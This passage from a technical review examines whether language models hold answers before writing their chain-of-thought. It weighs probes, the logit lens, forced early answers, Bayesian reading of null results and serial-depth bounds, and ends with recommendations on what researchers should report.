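Whether a model has an answer early depends partly on how hard the question is. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recalling facts, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both offer four options. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

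- A trained probe read the model's internal vectors.
- The model itself had to stop reasoning and answer immediately.
- Another language model read the text so far and reported whether it indicated an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe had at least 90 per cent confidence in one option throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

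Boppana and colleagues summarise this by comparing how fast the probe and the text reader improved, where a difference of 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Results also varied with model size. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance, so failing to find early answers in a small model is weak evidence about a large one.

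Ordinary linear probes, which read one token's vector at a time, were close to chance at every layer and position. The successful probes used attention: they learned how much weight to give each token and combined the vectors accordingly. This suggests that the information was at particular tokens that varied from one response to another, so a test of a single token could easily have missed it. But the linear probes had to work at any point in a long text, which is harder than working at a fixed colon, so their failure doesn't imply that the last token of the prompt never contains the answer.

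### Open numerical answers

A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information, a choice among four options contains two, and a whole number from 0 to 999 contains about ten. A model can answer "no" from a general sense that a sentence is implausible, but it can't produce 417 from a similarly vague impression. The high AUCs for two-way choices are therefore poor evidence that models have open-ended numerical answers before their written reasoning begins. None of these studies measured how often a lens or probe can find a multi-digit answer at the end of the prompt.

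The best evidence on numbers comes from forcing a model to answer early. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer at once, with a few extra tokens in which it could still compute. They tested three models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They used the term "commitment boundary" for the sentence that raised confidence the most.

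On the mathematics problems, the rise was usually sudden. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in a response was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Depending on the benchmark, the boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning in many responses from gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and after 43 to 68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b.

We can't estimate from this study how often models have a number before they write anything, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every response in which the model could already give the correct answer without reasoning. They also dropped every response in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5. These exclusions may explain a disagreement with Boppana and colleagues. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model affected the timing more than task difficulty did, but they had removed most of the easiest questions, where early answers are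 most common.

In the earlier example of 36 + 59, "95" became visible only with the last of four equal contributions. A model could likewise make steady progress towards a number over many sentences and show almost none of it in its forced answers, so a sudden rise in confidence doesn't prove that all the progress came from a single sentence.

There is direct evidence that the written steps mattered in these problems. Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's responses to a difficult mathematics competition and made the model answer again.

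| Share of numbers changed | Same answer after changes up to the boundary | Same answer after changes beyond the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The model was clearly using the numbers it had written before the boundary. If it had already known the answers and ignored its text, changing those numbers should have made little difference. The comparison does somewhat exaggerate how little the later text matters, because the original derivation stayed intact when the researchers changed only the later numbers.

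In many of its responses to one set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b would at first have given an answer different from its final one, with an average confidence of 0.69. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same early guesses, so the guesses weren't random. If a model can form such a guess before it starts to write, a search for its final answer at that point would find nothing, even though the model had already done enough work to favour another number.

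## When is a zero good evidence that nothing was computed earlier?

A zero on the logit lens is good evidence that the model had not already computed the answer if the lens would very probably have shown the answer otherwise. Similarly, a negative medical test is reassuring only if the test usually detects the disease. The strength of the evidence therefore depends more on how often the lens detects an answer the model has computed than on how small the reading is.

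### The lens as a detector

Three probabilities determine what we should conclude from a zero:

- p is the probability, before anyone applies the lens, that the model already has the answer.
- s is the detection rate, the probability that the lens shows an answer the model has.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the probability that the lens shows the answer when the model doesn't have it.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has a hidden answer despite the zero is

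p(1 − s) / [ p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f) ]

The term p(1 − s) covers answers that the lens misses, and (1 − p)(1 − f) covers cases where there is no answer and the lens correctly shows none. With f = 0.05, the formula gives these probabilities of a hidden answer after a zero:

| Detection rate s | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 10% | 49% |
| 0.4 | 7% | 39% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

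In the bottom row, the lens shows the answer equally often whether or not the model has it, so a zero doesn't change the probability of a hidden answer. If that probability starts at 50 per cent and the detection rate is 0.9, a zero lowers it to 10 per cent. The false-alarm rate, f, matters much less. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 would change the 10 per cent to 11.

The detection rate also depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the lens detects 90 per cent of the answers stored at the last token, but the model stores only half of its early answers there. A search at the last token then has a detection rate of only 0.45 for testing the claim that the model has no answer anywhere in the prompt. If the probability of an early answer was 50 per cent before the search, a zero lowers it only to 37 per cent. The detection rate is lower still for testing the claim that the model has done no useful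 work at all, because some useful work never takes the form of an answer.

It's tempting to take s from a published survey, but surveys report how often an answer was readable, which is a different quantity:

readable rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

In Zahedi and colleagues' survey of Gemma-3-4B-it, the logit lens could read the answer before the written reasoning on 39 per cent of multi-hop questions. The survey doesn't establish how many of the zeros on the other questions were misses. All of them could be, if the model always had the answer and the lens found it only 39 per cent of the time. But they could also all be correct, if the lens never misses, its false-positive rate f is 0.05, and the model had the answer on 36 per cent of the questions.

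A readable rate lies between f and s, so it sets a minimum for the detection rate s. In a search of the whole prompt, the lens read 89 per cent of the answers to simple retrieval questions, so s was at least 0.89 for that search on those questions. The survey sets no useful minimum for the ordering puzzles, because right answers were no more readable than wrong ones.

### Measuring the detection rate

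To estimate s, researchers need positive controls, which are questions where they know from other evidence that the model has the answer early. The controls should use the same model, token position and answer format as the question under study. One way to build them is as follows:

1. Choose questions with the same kind of answer, such as a three-digit number, and the same instructions after the question, so that the prompts end in the same way.
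2. Pair each question with a similar one that has a different answer. Replace the vector at the chosen position with the one from its partner, and keep the questions where the model's final answer changes to the partner's.
3. Apply the lens to the questions that remain, with the same layers, spellings and threshold as in the main search. The share of answers it shows is an estimate of s.
4. Repeat the search for wrong answers of the same kind to estimate f.

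Researchers should first check that the lens reproduces the model's output at the final layer. They would then use the positive controls to identify models on which the lens fails completely, such as the three omnimodal ones.

The estimate of how often the lens misses an answer can be too high or too low. Some replacements will succeed because they carry the numbers in the question, not the answer, so the lens will seem to miss answers that were never there. But replacements probably work best where the model stores the answer strongly and in one place, and those answers may also be the easiest for the lens to read, which would make the estimate too low.

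The number of controls matters too. If the lens detects the answer in 27 of 30 controls, the 95 per cent confidence interval for s runs from about 0.73 to 0.98. With even prior odds and f = 0.05, the probability of a hidden answer after a zero could be from 2 to 22 per cent.

Brauer and colleagues' work on filler tokens comes close to a positive control, because they confirmed by transplant that the filler positions affect the answer and also read those positions with the lens. Across two models and four tasks, the intermediate values were among the top two tokens in 35 to 85 per cent of examples. When they had another language model pick out the likely values from the top 50 tokens, recovery rose to between 82 and 94 per cent. They also tested this second model on lists without the true values, which showed that it was mostly choosing from the list rather than guessing from the task.

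The vectors were the same in both cases, so the detection rate, s, depends on the reading rule as well as the lens. With even prior odds and a false-alarm rate, f, of 0.05, the chance of a hidden value after a zero is 41 per cent if s is 0.35 and 16 per cent if s is 0.82. A more lenient rule will usually produce more false alarms too, so f needs to be measured again.

These figures may not hold at the end of a reasoning prompt. The transplants had an effect across hundreds of pairs, but this doesn't show that every example contained the value.

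A second decoder helps most if it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose two decoders each have a detection rate of 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and the prior probability that the answer was computed earlier is 50 per cent. If the decoders' errors are independent, two zeros lower that probability to 29 per cent. If they always succeed and fail together, two zeros lower it to 39 per cent, the same as one zero. The logit lens and the J-lens both end with W_U and score single tokens, so they will miss some of the same answers.

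### Making the model answer at once

Researchers can also estimate p without looking inside the model, by making it answer before it reasons. If the model had a finished answer it could use, it should usually be able to give that answer.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave two small models 200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. He interrupted the models after each step of written reasoning and made them give a final answer immediately.

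| Model | Before reasoning | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

After the first step, the 3B model could already answer 3.5 per cent of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7B model could answer 4.1 per cent. Each percentage represents about four problems, and the confidence intervals reach 9 and 10 per cent respectively.

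A result like this can be stronger evidence than the lens reading. If we take 2 per cent as the prior probability that the model has the right answer before it reasons, we could already be fairly confident, without the lens, that there was no finished answer. A zero from a lens with a detection rate of 0.05 leaves the probability at about 2 per cent, and a zero from a lens with a detection rate of 0.9 lowers it to 0.2 per cent.

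The figure depends on how the researcher prompts the model. In Garcia's other experiments, the 3B model answered 6 per cent of GSM8K problems from the question alone. Qwen 2.5-32B answered 30 per cent, so the low figures don't apply to larger models.

Garcia's main finding also complicates the readings taken after the first step. When the reasoning in the prompt was correct but ended with a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer in all 200 trials, whereas the 32B model did so in 1 per cent of its trials. A small model interrupted partway through its reasoning might repeat the last number it wrote even if it had a better answer. This can't affect the test before any reasoning, because the model hasn't written anything yet.

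He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, found a similar pattern on harder problems. With its reasoning erased, Qwen3-32B still solved about a third of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but almost none of the problems from AIME, a more difficult competition. They then kept only the beginning of its reasoning on the 2024 AIME problems and made it answer:

| Share of reasoning kept | Correct answers | Kept text already contained the answer |
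|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

If the model often had the answer well before writing it, its accuracy should have been higher than the share of texts that already contained the answer. It was slightly lower at all three points. That year's competition had only 30 problems, but the result gives no sign that the model had finished answers before it wrote them.

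A failure to answer at once is weaker evidence that the model did no partial work, since a model that has retrieved two facts but not added them will also fail. Brauer and colleagues cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which Gemini 3 Pro answered 18 per cent of questions that required three linked facts when it could not write out its reasoning. With 300 counting tokens as filler, it answered 34 per cent. So the model could have gone further within a single pass over the text on at least some of the questions it failed without filler. Greenblatt also found that repeating the question could help.

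An immediate-answer test should allow the model as many tokens after the question as the reasoning prompt has. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 recent models on four-digit multiplication without written reasoning. Counting from 1 to 100 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 72 to 82 per cent. But models don't necessarily use extra tokens to do more work on the question. In one of the experiments with Qwen3-235B, filler tokens still helped when they could not attend to anything before them.

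Without filler, accuracy on the multiplications ranged from 31.5 per cent for GLM-4.7 to 99.3 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B. On nested sums with five to seven operations, the same Qwen model scored only 18.9 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 99.8 per cent. GPT-5.5's figures may be less reliable because its interface did not let the researchers begin its answer for it. A copy of Qwen3.5-397B on the researchers' own computers scored 90.6 per cent on multiplication. A prior for hidden computation based on small models and school problems would therefore be far too low for a large model and a four-digit product.

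High accuracy shows that a model can find the answer in one pass, but it may not do so when it can write out its steps. DeepSeek V3, for example, may have postponed the work on the systems of equations when it had that option. If a model can answer immediately, p may be high or low, so the lens result matters more.

A correct immediate answer may not even show that the model can work through the steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the correct answer, the United States, because her name and that country often appear together. The researchers therefore left out questions where the name and the answer might have occurred together in training.

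*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by teaching models invented facts. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned pairs of these facts but could combine them only by writing out their reasoning. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one without writing anything out. When a question requires two invented facts, a zero for the final answer would therefore probably be right that the model hadn't computed it.

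### Limits on serial work in one pass

A transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps in one forward pass, because hidden results can only move upwards through a fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a formal version of this limit. If the number of layers is fixed and the numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, a circuit in the class TC⁰ can compute anything the transformer computes in one pass. These circuits have a fixed depth, a size at most polynomial in the input's length, and gates that take any number of inputs, including majority gates. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision.

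Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that some fairly simple problems lie outside TC⁰. One is combining a long sequence of rearrangements from A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects. A person would keep track of the arrangement and update it once for each item.

He and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem. With written steps, the models solved every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements. When they replaced the steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for guessing. They also trained models to give the running result at every position without written steps. Two-layer models were correct up to about the 8th rearrangement, four-layer models up to about the 30th, and eight-layer models up to about the 110th.

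These results show how a limit on serial computation can give us reason to trust a zero reading. A four-layer model that has to combine 128 rearrangements can't have the final answer at the end of the prompt except by luck, so a zero for that answer is correct however poor the lens is. But the model may well have done useful partial work by combining the first 30.

The results also show that a model can carry out more steps than it has layers. An eight-layer model handled about 110 steps, probably because it could combine neighbouring items in parallel. Merging pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on reduces 110 items to one in seven rounds. A question that takes a person ten steps might therefore need far fewer than ten layers.

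The theorem excludes nothing for a problem of fixed size, because it concerns what happens as the input grows without limit. A large enough lookup table can solve any problem of a fixed size in very few steps. For real models, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the number of elementary operations that must follow one another in a single pass. The bound is 6,206 for Gemma 3 4B and 11,662 for the 27B version.

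Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count operations differently and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · ( 4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17 )

L is the number of layers, d is the length of each vector, and S is the number of tokens. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 4B, with 34 layers, vectors of 2,560 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this gives 34 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,788. Most of these operations are additions inside matrix multiplications, so neither figure is a count of reasoning steps.

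A depth bound rules out a finished answer only if the question is known to need more serial operations than the bound allows. For most questions nobody knows the minimum, and (36 + 59) × 2 needs far fewer than the bound allows. The argument is useful for long simulations and similar problems, but not for ordinary arithmetic or questions that link two facts.

In practice, models fail well before they reach these limits. He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the A₅ problem, described as rotations of an object. Without written reasoning, none scored above 3 per cent, even with only four rotations. They scored no better on two other groups whose problems lie within TC⁰. Depth can't explain these failures, since a small four-layer transformer can track about 30 rearrangements. He and colleagues nevertheless present their results as exactly matching their theorems.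 The Qwen models had probably not learned a suitable method. The evidence that they had no finished answer at the end of the prompt therefore comes from their test scores, not from the theorem.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written reasoning helped only on benchmarks of a kind thought to be inherently serial, and not on tasks within TC⁰. That pattern doesn't always hold. At length 128, on one of the groups within TC⁰, He and colleagues' small transformers were right only a quarter of the time without written steps and every time with them. So even when one pass would be enough, we can't infer that a model has done the work early.

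These limits assume a standard transformer. A looped model such as Huginn-3.5B, or one that feeds a vector back in place of a written token, can do much more serial work before it writes anything. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B at 21,235 operations. For a related model that refines a whole block of text over many rounds, the bound is 608,016 if people can't interpret the drafts passed between rounds, and 23,571 if they can.

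### What to report with a zero

To let readers judge a zero, researchers should state:

- which token positions they searched, and which tokens come between the question and the prompt's end
- which layers they examined, with a separate reading for each layer and a check that the final one reproduces the model's output
- the answer's best rank as well as its probability, and the threshold they chose before looking
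- every token they counted as the answer, and any intermediate values they looked for
- how many positive controls they used, how they confirmed them and how many the lens detected, along with the readings for wrong answers of the same kind
- how often the model gets the same questions right when it has to answer immediately
- what a second decoder found, and how well a baseline does with only the text of the question
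- what happened when they replaced the vectors at the same positions, including which answer they predicted and how often the model gave it
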